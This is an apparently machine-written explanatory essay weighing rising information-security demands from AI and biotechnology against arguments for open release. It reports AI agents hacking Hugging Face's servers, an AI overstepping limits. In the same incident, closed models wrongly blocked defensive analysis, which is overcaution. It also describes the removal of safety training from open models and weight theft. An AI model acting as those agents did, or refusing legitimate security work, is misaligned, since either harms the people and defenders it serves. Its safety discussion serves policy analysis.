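# Why information security demands may rise with advanced biotechnology and machine learning

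## What is being protected, and from whom

Information security is the practice of protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from unauthorised access, use, alteration or destruction. Banks, hospitals and armies have practised it for decades, but machine learning and biotechnology have added new things to protect. In machine learning, software acquires its abilities from data instead of from programmer-written rules. Anyone with a copy of the resulting model and enough hardware can run it. Biotechnology, the engineering of organisms and their components, increasingly relies on digital files. Sequencing machines turn a virus's genome into text, and manufacturers turn text back into DNA. Specialists disagree about how far these changes raise the need for security, and about whether tighter security is the right response.

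### The aims of information security

The legal definition of information security in *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, which applies to federal agencies, lists three aims. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy it, and that its users can trust where it came from. Availability means that people entitled to the information can reach it reliably and on time. Everyday definitions tend to omit availability. For example, Zabel and Muehlhauser, who in 2019 suggested security careers to people worried about global catastrophes, described the field as stopping unauthorised users from accessing or altering information.

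Theft is a failure of confidentiality. When an intruder copies a model from a company's servers, which security engineers call exfiltration, the company no longer controls who has it. Tampering is a failure of integrity. Someone alters a model's training data or an entry in a genetic database, and people keep relying on it without knowing it has changed. Availability fails when an attacker locks or wipes a hospital's records.

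Misuse fits this scheme less neatly. A customer who pays for an AI service and asks it for help with a crime has stolen nothing and altered nothing. The company granted the access, and the harm comes from how the customer uses it. The usual remedy is to restrict who may use the service and for what, which makes it less available to everybody else, so protection against misuse tends to conflict with the third aim. RAND (2024), a report by the American research organisation on securing AI models, treats the misuse of legitimate interfaces as a separate problem and deals only with theft and copying. Its sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also keeps mainly to confidentiality. Much of the vocabulary that AI companies and governments now share comes from these two reports and concerns theft.

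### The assets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Outside estimates put the weights of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at terabytes of storage and its training cost at about $78 million. A thief who obtains the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief would still need hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that its designers fix before training begins. RAND put the cost of running the model in 2024 at under half a US cent for roughly 750 words, and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

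Algorithmic insights are techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers that people prefer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what a spy would have gained by obtaining this technique before its inventors published it. The spy would not have had a working model, but the spy's employer could have used the technique to improve every language model it trained from then on. To benefit, the employer would have needed computing power, data and engineers, which a thief of finished weights mostly does not need. Insights matter because they substitute for hardware. The same report cites an estimate that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and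 2023.

Training data is the material a model learns from, such as a large collection of web pages. Developers often gather it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so, as RAND points out, they have less exclusive control over it than over the weights. Secrecy does little to protect data that anyone can already read, so tampering is arguably the larger worry for public data.

A genome sequence is the order of the chemical letters in an organism's genetic material. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters. A laboratory protocol is a written procedure, such as the steps for growing a virus in cultured cells. Protocols leave out much of the practical skill, or tacit knowledge, that people gain only by doing the work, and specialists dispute how much protection this gap gives. A DNA order is a customer's request to a company that makes DNA. A university group,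 for example, might order the gene for a fluorescent protein and receive it in the post a few days later. The order contains the customer's identity and a sequence, which the company turns from a file into physical DNA.

Most of these assets can be stolen by copying a file, which leaves the original in place. The owner may never notice, and the copy is as good as the original. The thief can also make a thousand more for almost nothing, so seizing one computer achieves little. Stealing a vial from a freezer, by contrast, leaves a gap on the shelf, and the thief has to keep the contents alive and hold an object that the police can find and take back. Recovering the vial can help, although the thief may already have grown more of the organism or read its sequence.

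File sharing makes this worse. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, describes how the French company Mistral published the weights of its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Mistral meant to release that model, but a thief could distribute stolen weights the same way. NTIA adds that people who run a model on their own machines are harder to monitor than people who use it through a company's website. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

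### The attackers

Defending against a teenager with a downloaded hacking tool is very different from defending against a national intelligence agency. RAND therefore sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, skill, time, money and prior access available to the attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopted these classes unchanged. Each description below gives a rough upper limit for an attack of that class.

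| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
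| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; or an insider with far less money and expertise | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other trades | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
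| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe individual operations, so the same organisation can fall into more than one. A skilled hacker group is in OC2 when it sends the same attack to thousands of companies, but it might reach OC3 against a target it cared about. The most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of their operations are OC5. The budget for an operation rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. RAND pairs each class with a security level of the same number, which is meant to stop operations in that class.

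The attacker's class matters more for some methods of attack than for others. In the summary issued with its first report, RAND (2024) put the chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software at less than 20 per cent for an amateur and above 80 per cent for the most capable states. Other methods require little skill. The twenty specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several of them as feasible even for OC1, including the use of exposed passwords and wrongly configured systems. These estimates are expert judgements. The 32 people RAND interviewed for the earlier report agreed much more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and many of the national security experts among them said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The table defines OC4 and OC5 clearly, but what such attackers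 can do to a given company is much less certain.

Outsiders in the three lowest classes start with no access to the organisation they attack, whereas an insider, such as a senior researcher who can open the files as part of the job, already has it. RAND puts insiders in OC3, alongside criminal syndicates with far more money, because a robust defence against either takes a similar level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. In practice, an outsider can get inside help by bribing or blackmailing an employee, or by arranging for a confederate to apply for a vacancy. A hacker who has taken over an employee's laptop also appears on the company's network as that employee.

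Insiders can also leak information without meaning any harm. Participants in the 2025 workshop behind the report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were most concerned about human channels, including researchers who say too much in a conference talk or over drinks. A company can restrict the export of a multi-terabyte file but has no comparable control over what its staff remember.

### Information hazards and dual use

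All of this assumes an owner who wants to keep something secret. Sometimes the harder decision is whether to publish a finding, or whether to produce it at all. Bostrom (2011) gave this problem its usual name in *Information Hazards*, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A journal article can create such a hazard as readily as a leak can.

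Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be dangerous, of which three matter most here. Specific data can be dangerous, and his example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be dangerous without the details if a competent reader can fill them in. Other governments learned that a nuclear bomb project could succeed merely from proof that such a bomb was possible. Attention can be dangerous even when the facts are already public. A person who wants to do harm faces a long list of possible methods, most of them poor, and a well-meant warning about the best one shortens the search. This is a problem for anyone who writes about security, since an account of the worst weaknesses helps both attackers and defenders. Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms but leaves open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of open knowledge, which is what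 most later argument is about.

The benefits are hard to separate from the harms because much of the information is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A vaccine developer and a would-be attacker may want the same viral genome. AI models are an extreme case, since one set of weights may help a student, a chemist and a fraudster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast techniques that improve a model's medical reasoning with techniques that lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction. Most insights fall into neither group and make models better at many things. They do not settle whether society gains or loses when such general improvements spread, calling it "a complex and highly contested question".

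### What "more demanding" can mean

The claim that new technology will make security more demanding can mean that a breach would do more harm, that attackers are stronger, or that the system is harder to defend.

RAND begins its case with harm. Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their models, but future models may also affect national security, which would give the public a stake in how well they are guarded. Separately, attackers may become stronger, either because a more valuable target draws in states that would have ignored a lesser one, or because new tools make existing attackers more capable. RAND ranks attackers by their people, time and money, so a lone hacker with software that did the work of ten specialists would rank higher. A system can also become harder to defend while its attackers stay the same, for example because more employees need access to it or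 because customers expect it to be online at all hours.

If leading models keep growing in storage size, as RAND assumed in 2024, unauthorised copies become easier to spot or prevent, so a later model could be more dangerous in a thief's hands yet easier to guard. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between value and ease of defence. They give the example of the core idea of the transformer, the design on which modern language models rest, which they describe as compact enough to leak through one overheard phone call.

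Disputes about security often depend on which meaning the speaker has in mind. Evidence that a stolen pathogen design could kill many people does not show that anyone capable of using it is trying to steal it. Some readers take evidence that states can get past a company's defences to mean that companies must spend far more, while others conclude that nobody should rely on secrecy. An advocate of open release can accept everything in the table of attackers and still deny that a particular model would help those attackers do much damage. If the advocate is right, there is little reason to restrict access to it.

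Many researchers in AI and biosecurity conclude that protecting this kind of information from theft, tampering and misuse will become harder and more important. Others would share most models and data widely and put the effort into defences that work no matter who holds the information, such as vaccines and better-maintained software. Still others hold that strict secrecy fails because secrets leak and rivals rediscover them, or that it does harm by slowing useful research and leaving power with the few who keep the secrets.

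## The case that security demands rise

Predictions that information security will become more demanding usually start with what a thief could do with the information. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued this for AI and biology together. They expected leading AI projects to face increasingly skilled and well-funded attacks, including from states, as the technology improved. They worried most about AI powerful enough to transform society, because a malicious or careless group that could never have built such a system might steal one and be the first to use it.

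They also expected theft to make races between AI projects more dangerous. A project with a two-year lead, for example, can use some of that time for testing and for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend. If rivals can copy its work within weeks, it loses that lead. But espionage can also slow a race, since a government that learns its rival is far behind has less reason to hurry. Zabel and Muehlhauser described their view as common among people who had studied advanced AI for several years, although those people disagreed about the details and the relative size of the risks.

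Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, says in an interview excerpted in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, that whoever steals a model's weights can use further training to remove the safe behaviour its developer gave it. He thinks security can be worthwhile without being perfect. If better defences force a state to spend more, risk discovery and wait several extra months, the developer may have a better system by the time the theft succeeds.

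In biology, Zabel and Muehlhauser worried about defenders' own notes, such as a researcher's record of gaps in existing defences, compiled while studying treatments for different pathogens. Defenders' fears can influence attackers even without theft. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that public American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Zabel and Muehlhauser also had the impression that many national security specialists believed some states still ran such programmes. They feared that cheaper biotechnology would make these programmes more attractive, and they considered states the most likely source of sophisticated cyberattacks.

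### From materials to information

Lewis and colleagues argue that information is displacing physical materials as the main security concern in biology. Older safety rules deal with physical hazards, such as a toxin in a laboratory or a species that might escape into the wild. Many security rules still start from a list of organisms. The US policy they discuss covers research only if it involves both one of seven worrying types of experiment and an organism from a short list of dangerous agents. Work outside those limits can also produce hazardous information. For instance, a study of how a common medicine works might help someone adapt a pathogen to resist it.

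The danger of a finding depends on who might use it and what other resources they lack. Only a large, state-like organisation can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Biological findings fall at different points between these cases, because their users may also need money, equipment and tacit knowledge. The danger can also change over time. A virus's genome sequence became more hazardous once laboratories could build viruses from synthetic DNA.

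The paper supports its thesis with three disputes over scientific publications and reasoning about where biotechnology is heading. It does not count how often missing information, rather than missing materials or skill, has stopped an attacker. It therefore gives good reasons to expect the shift but little indication of how far it has gone.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom makes the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

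Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his example, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 how to cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing related work, but persuading them would have meant explaining why, which would have spread the secret. Other physicists would soon have worked it out anyway. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, so governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling these materials even though much of the physics is public. In Bostrom's imagined world, limiting their spread would depend on secrecy.

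Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to stop individuals before they act, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

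Ease of use and destructive power can substitute for each other. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one small, bulky nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive if that were possible. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom gives only modest support to secrecy, describing censorship as "at best a stopgap" because keeping a discovery quiet may be infeasible and does not prevent others from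 making it again. His general remedies are intensive surveillance and much stronger global governance, and he says almost nothing in the paper about their dangers. He thinks that when only a few laboratories can use a dangerous technique, vetting their staff and limiting access to some information may delay its spread while other defences catch up.

### The argument as five premises

Five premises cover most of what these writers claim:

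1. The same kinds of information will enable more harm.
2. More people will be able to use the information.
3. The attackers who want it will grow stronger.
4. The systems that hold it will expose more points of attack.
5. Leaks are irreversible.

The conclusion is that protecting the information will become both more important and more difficult.

**More harm.** Information enables more harm only if its user could not easily get it elsewhere. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find matters most and any one piece matters less while many others are missing. A stolen model that only repeated textbook virology would add little, however much it had cost to train, but one that could replace an experienced colleague might add a great deal to a group that had money and equipment but no expertise. How long the danger lasts depends on how the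 model is used. Sella Nevo of RAND says in the 80,000 Hours compilation that a stolen model may lose some of its value in economic competition once better models appear. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built newer ones.

**More users.** This premise requires that costs or skill requirements fall and that some of the new users have harmful aims. Bostrom thinks that any large population will contain such people. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to commit mass destruction and impossible to deter. Suppose the true figure is one in a million, regardless of skill. A technique that only 1,000 specialists can use is then unlikely to reach any such person, while one that 100 million people can use would reach about 100. These results depend heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, which is a conjecture.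 The number of capable users also affects how useful secrecy is. Lewis and colleagues see little point in hiding an easily discovered fact from a few sophisticated adversaries, who probably know it already, but hiding it may substantially hinder a large number of unskilled ones.

**Stronger attackers.** How much new tools help existing attackers is an empirical question. But more governments could send intelligence agencies after AI companies simply because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI matters to their military or economic power. In the same compilation, Nova DasSarma, an engineer who has worked on security at Anthropic, illustrates what a state can do with an attack that took over iPhones through a message the owner did not even have to open. The attackers wrote a file in an old image-compression format and arranged its instructions to work as logic gates, the basic switches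 of a computer. The phone's own software for unpacking images then behaved as a small computer that ran the attackers' program. The defences she could suggest were limiting what the phone had access to or doing without phones, both of which are hard for an organisation of any size.

**More points of attack.** People who work on AI security often stress how many parts a modern AI project has. The 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 had 31 authors, and developers on such a project each have a laptop and some access to the model. The project also relies on rented computers, data collection systems and a customer interface. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most large computing clusters use, has more than 20 million lines of code, and an error in any of this software may let an attacker in. An intruder who cannot enter an AI company directly may target its suppliers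 instead, by going through its cloud provider or stealing chip designs from the company that makes its processors. Attackers often don't need a technical flaw. In 2020 a group, probably of teenagers, tricked a few Twitter employees into giving up their credentials and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

However, a growing system becomes more exposed only if its complexity grows faster than the defenders' ability to contain it. DasSarma recommends encrypting old copies of a model and moving them to storage where retrieving them takes hours and sets off an alarm. An organisation that does this consistently can grow while leaving less within an intruder's reach.

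The premise that leaks are irreversible is the easiest to accept, since copied files are so hard to recall. But the harm from a leak can end even if the copies survive. A stolen description of a software flaw loses most of its value when users install the fix, and a pathogen's genome can similarly become less useful to an attacker once there is a vaccine. Bostrom allows for this when he describes vulnerabilities as closing once protective technology arrives.

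The conclusion does not need all five. Irreversibility makes each failure more serious and favours prevention over recovery, but it was equally true of leaked files twenty years ago, so it cannot explain why demands should rise. Protection becomes harder if either attackers grow stronger or systems become more exposed. It becomes more important if the information enables more harm or more people can use it, provided the other factor does not decrease. If neither the harm nor the number of people able to use the information increased, stronger hackers would still cost AI companies money, but the public would have little reason to care more than it does now. Greater harm would raise security demands even if attackers and systems stayed the same, because it would justify more protection.

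### How much protection is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, offer a way to make this precise. Their model describes a firm that must decide how much to spend on protecting one set of information. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. L is the expected cost of a successful attack, which is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. If the firm spends an amount z, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S. The firm's net benefit is

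(v − S) · L − z

and the best choice of z is the one that makes this as large as possible. At that point one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

The answer depends on how spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb's first class of formulas is

S = v / (az + 1)^b

where a and b measure how much protection the money buys. Each additional dollar helps, but less than the one before it. The best spending is then

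z* = [(v · a · b · L)^(1/(b+1)) − 1] / a

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The premises fit into this quite easily. More harmful information raises L, and so does a larger number of would-be thieves, because an attempt becomes more likely. Stronger attackers and more exposed systems raise v, or lower a because each dollar buys less protection.

In the hypothetical example below, an attack is certain, half of attacks succeed without extra spending (v = 0.5), and b = 1. Here a is measured per $1 million of spending.

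| Loss from a breach | Protection per dollar (a) | Best spending | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1 | about $12 million | 22% |
| $10 billion | 0.1 | about $214 million | 2% |
| $100 million | 0.01 | nothing | 50% |
| $10 billion | 0.01 | about $607 million | 7% |

When the loss rises a hundredfold and a stays at 0.1, the best spending rises about seventeenfold and the chance of a breach falls to a tenth. Even with the best spending, the remaining expected loss grows from about $22 million to about $224 million. In the last two rows, stronger attackers make each dollar of spending a tenth as effective. The firm should then spend nearly three times as much and accept a higher risk if $10 billion is at stake, but stop adding protection if only $100 million is.

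For $100 million, the $12 million is about a quarter of the loss the firm would expect without extra protection, while for $10 billion, the $214 million is about 4 per cent. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the formulas they studied, the best spending never exceeds about 37 per cent of that expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians later extended the result to many other formulas, while other researchers found cases in which it fails.

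### When defence is nearly hopeless

Gordon and Loeb also studied a second class of formulas, in which very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect:

S = v^(az + 1)

With a = 0.1, the first $10 million of spending squares the original probability. A vulnerability of 0.5 falls to 0.25, which is a large improvement, but a vulnerability of 0.95 falls only to about 0.90. The best spending is

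z* = ln(−a · v · L · ln v) / (−a · ln v)

and it is zero whenever −a · v · L · ln v is 1 or less. That happens when v is close to 0, because the information is already safe, and also when v is close to 1, because the money achieves too little. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company that is trying to sell one of its divisions. The news can leak from so many employees and business contacts that watching them all may not be worth the cost. A short algorithmic insight that hundreds of researchers know may be in much the same position.

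A firm with more at stake may then do best to spend less on security. In this second illustration, a firm with $100 million at stake and a vulnerability of 0.5 should spend about $18 million, which leaves a 14 per cent chance of a breach. If the information doubles in value to $200 million, and this attracts a state whose attacks would succeed 95 per cent of the time, the firm should spend nothing.

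The fall comes entirely from the stronger attacker. At any fixed vulnerability, higher stakes never reduce the best level of spending, and large enough stakes always justify some. In the same illustration, a firm with a vulnerability of 0.95 should begin to spend once the potential loss passes about $205 million. If the loss would be $10 billion, it should spend about $758 million, which would cut the chance of a breach to about 2 per cent. The threshold for spending rises to about $1 billion at a vulnerability of 0.99 and about $10 billion at 0.999. The objection that no company can keep a determined state out amounts to saying that vulnerability is very close to 1 and that money does little to lower it. If this is right, the premises about stronger attackers and exposed systems weaken the case for spending on secrecy, even though they make secrecy harder to achieve.

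The model has limits that matter for AI and biology. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets because they assumed a firm that cares only about average outcomes. A more cautious decision-maker would spend more, and a pandemic is well outside the range of losses they had in mind. They also assumed that a firm can buy protection in small amounts, but an isolated computing facility may be useless until it is complete. Their attacker also never reacts. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) calls the model one-sided for this reason and adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. Such an attacker should try harder when the information is worth more, so L and v may well rise together.

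The result also depends on whose losses L includes. In the first illustration, a company that would lose $100 million from a leak that costs the world $10 billion has reason to spend only $12 million on security, although spending $214 million would be best for the world as a whole.

### Forecasts of demand for security staff

Later evidence can be used to partly check a prediction Zabel and Muehlhauser made in 2019. They estimated that organisations working to reduce global catastrophic risks then needed about 3 to 15 security experts, mostly for AI, and thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years. They also considered it at least plausible that demand would exceed 75 if the leading AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated.

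By March 2025, less than six years later, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 91 jobs related to information security, out of 825 in total. Compared with the earlier figure, this count could overstate demand because it includes junior as well as senior roles, and the charity does not say how many focus on catastrophic risk. It could also understate demand because it covers only vacancies on one day and leaves out jobs already filled. Demand has very probably passed 25 and may well have passed 75, but nobody appears to have published a count that would settle it.

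Their account of the labour market has also held up. Open Philanthropy began looking for a security expert in February 2018 and had not found one when they wrote. Karnofsky later called the experience a hiring nightmare and recalled a security professional who laughed when he asked for help finding candidates. In 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* reported that AI companies often described security roles as very important and difficult to fill. Its 2026 career review, *AI security*, says learning about AI is much easier than acquiring security skills quickly. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, offered between $214,000 and $280,000 for an AI security researcher in San Francisco, according to a listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

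Much of this evidence comes from organisations that encourage people to enter the field. Security staff are also scarce well beyond AI, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of information security analysts across the whole economy would grow by 35 per cent between 2021 and 2031. AI companies would want to protect expensive trade secrets even if their models posed no danger to the public. The growth in hiring fits the prediction that attackers would take more interest in AI, but it is very weak evidence of how much harm a stolen model or genome could do.

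## The case for openness and resilience

Advocates of openness ask how much additional harm the theft of a model or genome would cause. They argue that if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, it is better to strengthen the attackers' targets than to guard the information.

### What a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, by their marginal risk. This is the risk of deliberate misuse that they add to what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible.

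The test used by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then describes the risk and the defences that existed before open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found six of them incomplete. None of the six shows by itself that open models have increased the danger, though they may still be right about it.

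Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for the job and defenders could use the new models too, with better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone can fine-tune an open model (train it further) to depict a particular person, then pass it to others who need no skill to use it. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so restricting them is generally not feasible. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against the specially adapted models and the distribution of the images.

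The test has weaknesses that matter to people who are wary of openness. A lack of good evidence for a risk does not show that the risk is low, and a developer who releases a model on that basis cannot take it back. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out unforeseen dangers and offers no way to weigh risks against benefits. The low rating for software flaws assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, so it needs rechecking as models improve. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Even a good comparison made at release can go out of date, because users may later fine-tune the model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

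The baseline is also a problem. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last one released, a series of releases can add up to a large increase in danger without any of them failing the test. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) object to a similar excuse among scientists, who often say a paper does no harm because someone else would soon publish the same thing. They suggest researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

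### Defences at the point of harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, developed the wider argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and think that people can keep it under control and that it will take decades to transform the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that safeguards inside a model can never be the main defence against misuse, because the model usually lacks the context to recognise it. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password may ask a model to write a persuasive email. A marketing department makes the same request, and the model can't tell which of them is asking. It can avoid helping the criminal only by refusing both, which would make it much less useful. Email filters, browser warnings and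 staff training work better because they deal with the attack where it arrives, regardless of who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where an attacker has to obtain materials, including the screening of DNA orders.

They contrast this approach, which they call resilience, with nonproliferation, meaning policies that try to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They object that governments would need ever more intrusive controls to keep the technology scarce, because many organisations have already published their code, data and training methods, and training costs keep falling. They also think that nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If thousands of applications depend on a few closed models, one flaw can expose all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s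 spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. A government that has relied on scarcity may also have few other defences in place when somebody steals the weights.

A 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, looks at how society coped with earlier digital threats. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to expose its flaws, have for years found bugs on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders. The US government also once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations reversed those restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be rough. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search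 engines.

The main difficulty with resilience is building it. Kapoor and Narayanan call for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, better tracking of dangerous biological materials, and bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws. These measures need money and cooperation from many agencies, and they concede that the US government's record so far is underwhelming. If a developer releases a dangerous model before the defences exist, the public bears the risk in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so restrictions gain little time. But they accept that a delay can help defenders prepare, and even a few months might be valuable to a hospital that used the time to improve its security.

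People can support resilience without sharing this view of AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the discussion forum LessWrong, rejects the inference that AI is like past technologies because its impacts have been gradual so far, but allows that the policy conclusions may be right. If AI is abnormal, slowing down defenders would be an even worse mistake, but wide release is harder to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor say that better early warning and protection for whistleblowers would help whatever AI turns out to be, whereas promoting open models could make a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They still recommend promoting open models, cautiously and with readiness to change course. A reader who takes superintelligence more seriously than they do could accept most of their programme but reject the promotion of open models.

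### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Technology companies took up the case for openness in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. On 24 July, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories that day. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported 77 within three days, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google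 and OpenAI.

Most of the letter, whose full text is in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), is about competition, cost and American leadership, but two paragraphs concern security. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that intruders can breach closed models too, that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure, and that outside researchers can find and fix more weaknesses when they can examine a model directly.

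Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from firms such as Nvidia. Anthropic, the best-known company that did not sign, has the opposite financial interest because it sells access to closed models.

The signatories gained a good example that same month, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The incident shows that refusals can obstruct a defender in an emergency.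 But a closed provider could have met the same need by exempting vetted security teams, so the argument for giving everyone the weights is weaker than the argument for giving defenders reliable access.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on 27 July. He wrote on the company's website that Anthropic had never sought a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also dismissed a ban on American firms using Chinese models because he thinks "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He favours mandatory safety testing for all capable models, open or closed (Quartz, 2026). The signatories held that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, but Amodei thought it at least as likely to make them harder to develop.

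His side's most concrete evidence is that users can remove a model's safeguards. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, and CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Nobody can monitor a model on a private computer this way, and the user can also remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has a version altered in this way, and a search of Hugging Face for the usual name of the technique returned more than 8,000 models. That count doesn't measure how many people use the altered models for harm, and Mindgard sells protection against such problems. Still, because the training is easy to remove, an open model's refusals will not stop a determined user.

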